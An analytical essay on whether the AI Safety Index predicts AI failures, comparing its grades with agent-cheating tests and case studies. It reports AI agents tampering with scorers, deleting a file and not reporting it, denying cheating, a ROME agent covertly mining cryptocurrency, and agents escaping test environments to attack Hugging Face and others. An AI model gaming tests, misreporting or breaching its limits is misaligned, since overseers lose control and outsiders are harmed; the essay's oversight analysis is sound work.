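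The averages are lower than the published scores because the institute appears to round its letters down. Removing information sharing leaves the order unchanged except that Alibaba Cloud overtakes Z.ai. The same swap occurs when all six letters are averaged, because the two companies are only 0.01 points apart and rounding can easily reverse them. The other seven companies would keep their places for any exact scores that round to their letters.

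Disclosure may still have a large influence on the index. Across the nine companies, the information-sharing grade correlates at about 0.98 with the average of the other five grades, so removing it removes almost no information. Companies that disclose more may be safer, but reviewers may also give low marks in every domain to companies they know little about. There are signs of this in the report, which gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment on the grounds that they offer "little to no substance to assess".

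Suppose two companies run identical safety tests, but only one publishes them. If the one that publishes receives a B for risk assessment and the other an F, their overall scores will differ by 0.5 points, more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The company that doesn't publish may deserve a lower mark, since nobody can check its work, but withholding the tests doesn't make its models more dangerous.

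The problem may be worst for the Chinese companies. The institute notes that voluntary commitments are common in the United States, whereas Chinese companies respond more to government rules and draft standards. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this, but a company that discloses a lot to its regulator and little to the public would still be at a disadvantage.

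False disclosures can also distort the index, because the institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. The institute leaves out some important practices, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies reveal so little about them. Someone who stole a model could run it without any of the developer's safeguards, but the index can't show which company is most exposed to that danger.

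### What confidential grades leave unknown

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and publishes only the averages. This may help reviewers be frank about companies they deal with professionally, but it means outsiders cannot calculate how much the reviewers agree. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

How much reviewers disagree determines which differences between companies are meaningful. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain, and their grades typically differ from the average by 0.7 points, or about the difference between a C and a B-. If their errors are independent, each company's overall score would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.25 points. The gap between two companies would have to exceed about 0.35 points to be statistically significant. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38) would be just large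 enough, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind (0.27) would not.

These figures are only an illustration, and the true ranking may be steadier. A reviewer who is harsh with every company lowers all the scores in a domain without changing their order. Harshness towards one company is a bigger problem, as is weighing a fact for one company and ignoring it for another. The index contains at least one example of the latter. According to the evidence in the report, seven of the nine companies sought or accepted military work or were accused of helping an army, and the other two denied such accusations. But reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case.

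Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. Relying on that absence is risky if staff are afraid to complain. Publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously would let outsiders measure such disagreements.

### Past harm in the grade

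The index is partly a lagging measure. One of the two indicators that the Future of Life Institute added in 2026 covers serious public safety incidents and how the company responded. Most of the incidents it lists concern harm to users and other members of the public, including lawsuits over suicides and xAI's chatbot Grok making sexualised images of real people.

These failures are serious, but like minor injuries at a refinery, they may reveal little about the risk of a different kind of accident, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment. One entry is closer to that kind of accident. During training, an Alibaba agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do either. The company's firewall caught the activity. Alibaba's researchers described the episode in a paper, and the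 company could have avoided the entry by not disclosing it.

Reviewers graded whole domains, so outsiders who want to test the index against new failures cannot remove the incident indicator alone. They can remove the entire current harms domain, but this also discards benchmark scores and other useful evidence. On the remaining letter grades, the top four companies keep their order and xAI rises from seventh to fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though those three are close enough that rounding could account for the change.

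### Grades compared with how models behave

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures models' behaviour directly, and one of its tests records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

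Cheating also matters outside tests, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The table shows the cheating rates beside the institute's scores from July. Z.ai's figure is a range because the published summaries give a range covering four models with downloadable weights. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) says these models came from Z.ai, Nvidia and Moonshot.

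| Company | Index score | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

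If each company is judged by its best model in the table, the two rankings agree except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. A random ranking of five companies would come at least that close in 5 of 120 orders, or about 4% of the time. This is mildly encouraging for the index, especially because the institute finished collecting evidence months before Gray Swan published its results.

However, the agreement depends on that choice of model. If each company is represented by its worst model in the table, Google DeepMind drops from third to last, and a random ranking would agree at least as closely about 24% of the time. Nobody specified in advance which model should represent a company, so the more favourable figure is somewhat suspect. Cheating in a test is also different from causing an accident, and a company whose models often cheat may have better controls to stop them from doing damage.

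Small differences in the cheating rates are uncertain too. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to that of OpenAI's best models or nearly as high as Gemini 4 Neon's. An error of that size would not bring Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash near the leaders.

Other tests put the companies in a different order. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had given cybersecurity tasks. As 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reported, the three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and the two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. Most of the five would not admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The main disagreements are:

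| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall | Company practices | Anthropic first, OpenAI second, Google DeepMind third |
| AI Safety Index, risk assessment | Testing for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI narrowly ahead of Anthropic |
| Gray Swan, cheating | Agents doing ordinary tasks | OpenAI's best model ahead of Anthropic's |
| AI Security Institute, cheating | Agents doing cybersecurity tasks | Both Anthropic models ahead of all three OpenAI models |
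| Gray Swan, prompt injection | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads | Google's newest models among the strongest |

The two cheating tests don't contradict each other, because they used different models and different tasks. OpenAI may have reduced cheating between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, or its models may cheat more on cybersecurity tasks than on others. The prompt injection results come from the same tracker as Gray Swan's cheating rates, which suggests that a model can behave well in one respect and less well in another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reported on a further test of safeguards against misuse, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI held up while those from Google and xAI did not.

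### One grade for many models

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both came from Google DeepMind. The company has one board, one safety framework and one grade, so these cannot explain the difference. The AI Security Institute's researchers think that cheating depends heavily on a model's specific training methods, which can change between releases. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the company's overall score in the index hardly changed between editions.

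The danger also depends on which model does the work. Suppose a customer uses Google's agents for tasks like those in Gray Swan's test. The agents will cheat about 13% of the time if Gemini 4 Neon does 90% of the work and Gemini 3.8 Flash does the rest, but about 57% of the time if the shares are reversed. Google DeepMind's grade is a C in both cases. eWeek similarly warns that the index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

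Tests of a model, such as Gray Swan's, can measure how often an agent cheats, but not whether anyone at the company would notice, or whether a safety team could stop a release over the objections of senior executives. The institute's reviewers considered such questions, and criticised OpenAI for allowing its leaders to override its safety advisory group and Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear who can halt a release. Someone assessing the risk from a particular model would want to know both how often it misbehaves and how the company responds when it does.

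Gray Swan's independence is also limited. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may be its customers. It does pay for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and it keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

### The case for scorecards that predict nothing

A scorecard can reasonably have a purpose other than forecasting accidents. The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that it wants to counter this by making companies' practices visible and comparable. Companies with low grades would then face pressure to improve. When the institute published its first scorecard, its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

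Some evidence suggests that the index has increased disclosure. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced for the institute that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time and had provided important new information. Anyone can read the companies' answers, so this disclosure is useful even if the grades are inaccurate. But participation did not grow in 2026, when five of the nine companies in the index answered, compared with five of eight in 2025.

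The evidence that scorecards improve conduct is weaker. Seven of the eight companies that the institute graded in both editions scored lower in the second, and four companies had weakened their promises to pause. The companies might have retreated further without the index. Five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching and may have influenced them more than the grades did. A better test would be whether companies improve faster on practices the index covers than on similar ones it leaves out.

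If public pressure leads companies to improve their safety practices after a low grade, it will be harder to judge how well the index predicts incidents, as with restaurants that clean up after a bad inspection. A company could also raise its grade by improving only its documents, without reducing the danger.

The specific criticisms may be more useful than the grades, because outsiders can check whether a company acts on them. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its models "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. For its next model, OpenAI could publish the dates when staff began using it widely and when the outside testers finished.

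## What could be seen before AI failures happened

Several AI failures are now documented well enough to show who saw signs of trouble beforehand. In the clearest cases, employees had noticed that a control was weak, but the company carried on. Public ratings gave no such warning. Four companies have said that their models attacked real outside systems during testing in 2026, and those companies held the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

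### Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone.

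Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, had emailed executives and lawyers about the cars. He wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents, that one had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that drivers who repeatedly broke the rules rarely lost their jobs. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December.

The NTSB found older problems too. In late 2017 Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Managers could review recordings of the drivers but rarely did, and the self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

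People inside Uber could see all of this, but outsiders could see very little of it. Arizona supervised self-driving tests lightly, and the NTSB listed this as a contributing factor in the crash. Uber had little time to act on Miller's email, although the conditions he described had existed for months. It suspended testing after the crash and put two employees in each car when it resumed that December.

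The frequent damage to Uber's cars was a weaker warning than the lone driver and the disabled brakes. The NTSB counted 37 crashes involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's, and none of the 37 was fatal. Having a lone driver and disabled brakes left one person, with little to do for hours, as the only safeguard if a software error endangered a pedestrian. An analyst using the NRC's method for nuclear plants would have asked how often that person looked away, which Uber could have measured from its recordings.

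### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and reinforced people's anger or doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's account, published that May, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the automated test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. The company released the update on the basis of the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. Nobody outside the company could have seen the disagreement. Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release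 even when the results looked good.

The trial misled OpenAI much as the injury rate misled BP. It measured whether users liked the model, and people often like being flattered. The testers had noticed something that none of the figures measured.

This does not mean a company should always side with uneasy testers. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had expressed similar doubts about all five, their doubts could not have identified the bad one. OpenAI could check its records to see whether they had.

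### Grok's failures and xAI's grades

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Warning signs were already public. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised to review future changes and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two days before the July posts, xAI changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. After the posts, xAI removed that instruction and apologised.

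Before Grok's posts, the first edition of the AI Safety Index, in December 2024, had given xAI a D-, ahead of only Meta among six companies. The second edition can't count as a forecast because the institute released it on 17 July 2025 (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*), nine days after the posts.

A worse failure began in late December 2025, when X users got Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, in very large numbers. Again there had been public signs. In August, journalists had shown that xAI's image generator would produce topless videos of a celebrity. CNN later reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal. xAI restricted the feature in January, under pressure from regulators in several countries.

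The index did not single xAI out this time. The Winter 2025 edition, published a few weeks before the scandal, gave xAI an overall grade of D and ranked it fourth of eight companies. A random ranking would have placed it fourth or lower five times in eight. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named xAI, Meta and DeepSeek as having some of the worst possible grades for existential safety, but that part of the index concerns the control of far more capable AI, not image generators. xAI's overall grade fell to an F only in July 2026, after the failure.

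Grok's record was a better guide than safety frameworks. Anyone who expected the next trouble to come from the company that had trouble most recently would have picked xAI.

### OpenAI's warnings before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in security tests reached real outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. The company had more warning than in any of the other cases:

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who knew | Response |
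|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the incident | Two employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Senior executives, by email | Executives said the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and used the internet when the tests did not allow it | An internal team | Leaders who handled the problem in July did not grasp the significance of this activity |
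| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents | On-call staff | They decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an internal service to fail | The security team | It fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | A second alert reported unusual activity | Security staff | They began stopping the tests, and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

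A New York Times investigation made the emails public in September. The Straits Times also published it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI took no extra security measures in response, according to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* uses OpenAI's technical report to describe the June alert.

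The employees had identified a control that turned out to be weak. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the tests, and that the company learned of the intrusion about a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

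Executives could have checked the employees' complaint at the time by asking who was watching the tests and how quickly they would notice a problem. They didn't need to know how often such warnings come true to do this, and the same was true of checking Lochridge's warning about the Titan submersible.

The sightings in May and the alert in June failed to prompt action for different reasons. In May, the people who saw the activity worked in a different part of the company from the people who later had to act on it. In June, the right people looked at the evidence and judged it tolerable. That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, and letting one test continue might have been reasonable if OpenAI's staff receive many such alerts and nearly all prove harmless. But the agents had already got past limits OpenAI had set, so a control had failed whether or not any harm followed. OpenAI conceded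 in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The security team treated the episode as a software fault, fixed the software in July and let the tests resume. Within days, the agents found other ways around their limits. A safety indicator that recorded whether the team had closed the case on time would still have shown a good result.

Outsiders had much less evidence. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that independent researchers found flaws that let them see OpenAI's internal messages and code, as well as users' chats. The researchers said OpenAI at first dismissed their reports. Liu and colleagues' study of data breaches suggests that badly managed networks are a useful warning sign. However, the independent researchers found the flaws at OpenAI in the months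 before September, so they may have found some or all of them after the July incident. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

Independent investigators have not confirmed the whole sequence. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, so the public account of May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

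After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and spent more on monitoring and isolating its tests. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

### Two signs that OpenAI measured afterwards

In its investigation, OpenAI also looked back at a training run that contributed to the main model and found that two kinds of misbehaviour had become more common as training went on: probing the limits of the test environment and communicating with other agents without permission. Either trend could have served as a leading indicator, because it would have been a reason to hesitate before giving the model a demanding security test.

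But OpenAI found these trends with monitoring that it had improved after learning from the incident. The monitoring it had at the time might have shown a weaker trend, or none. To learn whether the trend predicts incidents, OpenAI would need to run the improved monitor on earlier training runs, including those whose models never caused an incident. If misbehaviour rose just as steeply in most of the runs without incidents, the trend would be a poor warning sign.

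Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a previously solved one.

This evidence is unusually good because it includes a comparison group. OpenAI knew before the test began which tasks were unsolved, and the other 700 tasks show how agents behaved without that sign. The evidence comes from one test at one company, and discussing a task is not the same as attacking an outside system. Still, a test manager could use it to decide which runs to watch most closely, which a company-wide grade cannot do.

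### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which its models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest run dated from April, but Anthropic discovered the intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure, when it searched the records of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by late July had not noticed the intrusions either.

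The main sign was in the test records. In the four runs that caused the most serious breach, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that its target was real, and carried on. Anyone who read that passage in April would have known that something was wrong. Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, could both have reviewed such records more thoroughly. They had also misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither had checked carefully enough.

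Spot checks might have missed the problem. If Anthropic had read a random tenth of the 141,006 records, it would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six. It needed to search for a particular kind of event. Anthropic began that search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It told the contractor and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. It has since promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on contractors.

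In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a small group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, apparently using the credentials of someone who worked for an outside contractor. Nobody has established a link with the testing incidents, which involved models getting out rather than unauthorized people gaining access. At most, the report could have prompted an earlier look at how Anthropic supervised its contractors in general.

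Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than OpenAI's were. OpenAI's models defeated controls, whereas Anthropic's had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a connection was open by mistake. The distinction favours Anthropic, and the company admits that it is not perfectly clear-cut, since one of its models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real. But it matters for choosing indicators, because a rising rate of rule-breaking in training might have been a warning sign for OpenAI but would not have revealed Anthropic's open connection. An engineer could have found that by testing the machine before the exercise started.

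According to 凤凰网, Google and Meta also said that their most advanced AI had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. Meta's disclosure, like Anthropic's, came in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. As at Anthropic, any earlier warning signs had not led the company to discover the problem while it was happening.

### The scorecard before the testing incidents

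The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index came out on 7 July, according to Axios. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, narrowly ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four days later, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The index ranked Anthropic first overall, although Anthropic's models had already broken into at least one organisation in April. Anthropic did not know about this at the time, so the institute that publishes the index could not have known either.

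The four companies with testing incidents were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which ranked first to fourth of nine. A random ranking would put those four at the top, in any order, 0.8% of the time (1 in 126). The index therefore had a statistically significant relationship with the incidents, but in the wrong direction, and treating a high grade as a sign of safety would have given worse predictions than chance.

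A fairer test uses the Winter 2025 edition, which the institute published before any of the 2026 incidents. Meta was then sixth of eight. A random ranking would place the four companies at least that high in 4 of 70 cases (5.7%), which is just short of significance. Neither result supports using the grades to forecast this kind of failure, and the pattern has several possible explanations.

### Whether the grades measured the wrong things

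None of the index's 37 indicators covers the isolation of test environments. One indicator's definition includes the word "containment", but the Future of Life Institute uses it to mean controlling people's access to AI models. Preventing the failures of 2026 would have required keeping models inside their test environments.

The indicator closest to these failures covers how companies monitor and control the models they use internally. The evidence given to reviewers described real safeguards, but they did not cover where the failures happened. OpenAI had publicised a system that reviews everything its internal coding agents do in standard use, including their reasoning, but the July incident happened in security tests, where OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards. Anthropic had promised that, for models able to automate research, it would collect records of all critical AI development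 work and have AI search them for trouble. Meanwhile, the records of its own testing incidents went unexamined for up to three months.

Reviewers gave the leading companies credit in risk assessment for testing "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with requests that a public model would refuse. This is a sensible way to learn what a model can do. But a high grade for risk assessment is no evidence that the company can run such tests safely, because a company can be good at identifying dangerous capabilities and still be careless about containing the models that have them.

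The first explanation, that the index did not measure the control that failed, is well supported. It would explain a ranking unrelated to the incidents, but it does not explain why the highest-ranked companies had all of them.

### Whether the leaders ran more dangerous tests

The five companies with no known incident of an agent escaping from a hacking test all received a D- or an F for risk assessment. If they ran few of these tests, their agents had few opportunities to escape.

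Anthropic found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Another company with the same rate that carried out only 5,000 such runs would have about a 19% chance of having any affected runs, so a clean record would not be a sign of better controls. This calculation treats runs as independent, which they were not, because four of the six came from the same test.

The leaders also have more capable models, and OpenAI attributes its incident partly to how capable and persistent its agents have become. Capability is a less convincing explanation in Anthropic's case, because its models used basic techniques that weaker models might also manage. Greater exposure is therefore a plausible explanation with some supporting evidence. To confirm it, researchers would need to know how many security tests all nine companies run, and of what type. Grades for published testing are not enough,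 because a company with a low grade may still test extensively in private.

### Whether the leaders looked harder

Detection bias affected the comparison in Anthropic's case. If the company had not searched its records in July, it would have appeared to have no incidents, and so would any other company that had the same problem and did not look. Two of its victims had noticed nothing, so they could not have reported the problem.

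In the most serious incident on record, Hugging Face detected and announced an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The attack would have become public even if OpenAI had never searched, although its source might have stayed unknown for longer. Better detection and greater openness therefore help explain the number of incidents on record, but not this incident.

A similarly thorough search for incidents at xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral would help settle whether these low-ranked companies really had fewer of them. If it found several, the inverted ranking would disappear.

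### Whether a shared contractor was to blame

All three of Anthropic's incidents involved test environments run by Irregular. One misunderstanding about internet access contributed to all of them, so they are not three independent signs of poor practice at Anthropic. A contractor that works for several developers could also spread the same flaw among companies with quite different grades.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said the attack on Hugging Face was unconnected with other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute. The contractor therefore accounts for some of the incidents, but not the one with the most evidence of earlier warnings.

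A shared contractor also weakens the statistical evidence, because the figure of 1 in 126 holds only if each company's failure was a separate event. If two or three of the four failures had a common cause, fewer independent cases support the apparent link between high grades and incidents. Anthropic and its peers could still have checked a contractor's work before relying on it, so using one does not remove their responsibility.

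The evidence most strongly indicates that the index left out the relevant control and that at least one company found its incidents only because it looked for them. Greater exposure probably contributed. Nothing in these cases suggests that good safety practices made the incidents more likely.

### Companies with the same signs and no known incident

Every case above ended in a failure, so none of them can reveal false alarms. For public signs, the nine companies in the index allow a rough comparison. The table counts only incidents in which models attacked outside systems during testing in 2026:

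| Public sign | Companies with the sign | Of these, had an incident | Companies without it | Of these, had an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade of F | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| D- or F for risk assessment | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| No published safety framework | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Did not answer the institute's survey | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Weakened a promise to pause | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The first four signs are the ones most people would find alarming, but none of the companies that showed them had a known incident. DeepSeek and Mistral showed all four. The signs may have been false alarms, or these companies may have had incidents that nobody has found. Alibaba Cloud is a borderline case because its ROME agent connected to an outside computer during training, but the company's firewall caught it. If ROME were counted as an incident, each of the first four signs except the overall F grade would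 have one success, which would barely change the overall result.

The last sign is not a reliable predictor, even though every company that weakened a promise to pause had an incident and no other company did. Only companies that had made such a promise could weaken it, and those were large American developers with very capable models and extensive testing. A top-four safety ranking separates the companies that had incidents from the others equally well, and weakening a promise was considered as a possible sign only after the incidents.

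The signs inside companies are harder to compare. The New York Times obtained emails about monitoring at OpenAI, and OpenAI published a timeline of its missed alerts, because there had been an incident. Employees at other developers may have sent similar emails about tests that went well. There is also no public count of the alerts that OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed correctly. According to 凤凰网, security executive Joshua Saxe told the newspaper that OpenAI's security was what he would expect of a research lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors. That description would fit several of OpenAI's rivals, so it is little help in predicting which company will fail next.

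A model could have obtained internet access in every run Anthropic searched, but it broke into something in only six. Possible access was therefore nearly always a false alarm. It was still worth preventing, because Anthropic did enough runs to expect several break-ins, and someone could have checked the connection before the first one.

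## Which practices AI developers could be measured on, and whether the measures would hold

Before the incidents of 2026, AI developers could have measured how many of their test machines had an open internet connection and how much of their agents' activity anyone was watching. The argument for measuring developers on practices like these has four premises:

- Failures grow out of weak controls that exist beforehand.
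- Someone can observe at least some of these weaknesses in time to act.
- The link between weak controls and failures in other industries carries over to AI.
- The link survives once companies know which practices count.

All four must be at least roughly true for a good reading to mean that a company is safer, and all four are open to dispute.

### Accidents without an obvious weak control

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems, however carefully people run them. These systems combine interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, where a fault spreads too fast for anyone to stop it. Faults that are harmless alone can then combine to cause a disaster. Inspectors who check each part separately won't find the dangerous combination, and they can't check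 every combination, since 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

AI agents fit this description fairly well because they act quickly, use many tools and exchange messages with other agents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, so a model's good test results don't establish that the whole system is safe.

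But Kroll and colleagues also argue that the hazards behind Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Challenger were well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them. They reject the idea that these disasters were freak combinations nobody could have foreseen. Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example, yet the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. The AI incidents of 2026 also involved plain weaknesses, including an open connection at Anthropic and poor monitoring at OpenAI.

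This reply relies on hindsight. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that the preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush and a culture of "no bad news", are widespread in information technology, so they can't be used to predict which company will fail next.

Measurement is worthwhile even if Perrow is partly right, as long as a good share of failures begin with a weakness someone could have measured. Companies can find that share by recording, for each failure, whether any measure gave a bad reading first. Perrow's theory also suggests other things to measure, such as how many systems an agent can reach and how quickly staff can shut it down.

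### Getting access to the figures

Most of the relevant figures are private, and some are much harder to collect than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI companies' own research, ranks its measures of oversight by effort. The easiest to collect include how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and which permissions their AI systems hold. Counting incidents of AI subversion takes somewhat more work. Reviewing afterwards how well oversight performed takes the most, but would probably show the most about whether a control works.

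The same paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets and give an industry-wide rate, but they can't show which company is the most dangerous. A regulator would need each company's figures, even if the public saw only the totals.

The objection about access is therefore mostly practical. Auditors and regulators could see these figures if companies agreed or the law required it. Until then, outsiders can calculate very few of them.

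### Controls that a new model outgrows

In other industries, the link between safety metrics and major accidents is modest or untested, so they offer no strong evidence that such metrics would predict accidents in AI. A control that worked on one AI model also may not work on the next, a problem that refineries mostly don't have.

Measures of a control's strength need a fresh test for each new model, because whether a test environment can withstand a deliberate escape attempt depends heavily on the model inside. Checking for open connections and answering alerts depend on the staff, so measures of that work should carry over better from other industries.

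Staff can keep carrying out human review after it has stopped working. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep human oversight in name while losing the ability to scrutinise what AI recommends, for example because reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A company might truthfully report that a person approved every change even though nobody understood most of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors meet the people responsible for AI-produced research and test whether they understand it.

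These replies only partly answer the objection. Fresh tests show how well a control works on today's model, and nobody can be sure that a test has revealed everything a model can do.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target". For example, if a regulator starts to penalise overdue repairs, a company short of staff can close the files without hiring anyone, and the number of overdue repairs will no longer indicate the danger.

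Safety audits have often failed in a similar way. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined what the investigators in 44 major accident reports said audits could have done differently. They found nine kinds of failure in four groups. Auditors misjudged a threat's importance, or did too little about known problems that were getting worse. People were confused about an audit's purpose and scope. Auditors also focused on paperwork instead of operations, or missed a threat while praising the site's performance, which the researchers call "failing silently". The nuclear regulator's green ratings for Davis-Besse are a clear example of silent failure.

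*Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), a study of workplace safety audits, describes companies that produced paperwork just for the audit and came to treat the score as the goal. It concludes that auditing had become a ritual. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people unwarranted reassurance. Barkett and colleagues expect the same in AI and think a company could comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe.

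None of this shows how often audits fail, because all 44 reports followed a major accident and so leave out any audit that prevented one. *Auditing of AI* (2024) takes a more moderate view, based on the history of food safety, that audits can reduce the risk of incidents but never eliminate it. It adds that no audit is stronger than the institutions behind it. That is reasonable, but the study of American hospital accreditation suggests that the reduction may be too small to detect.

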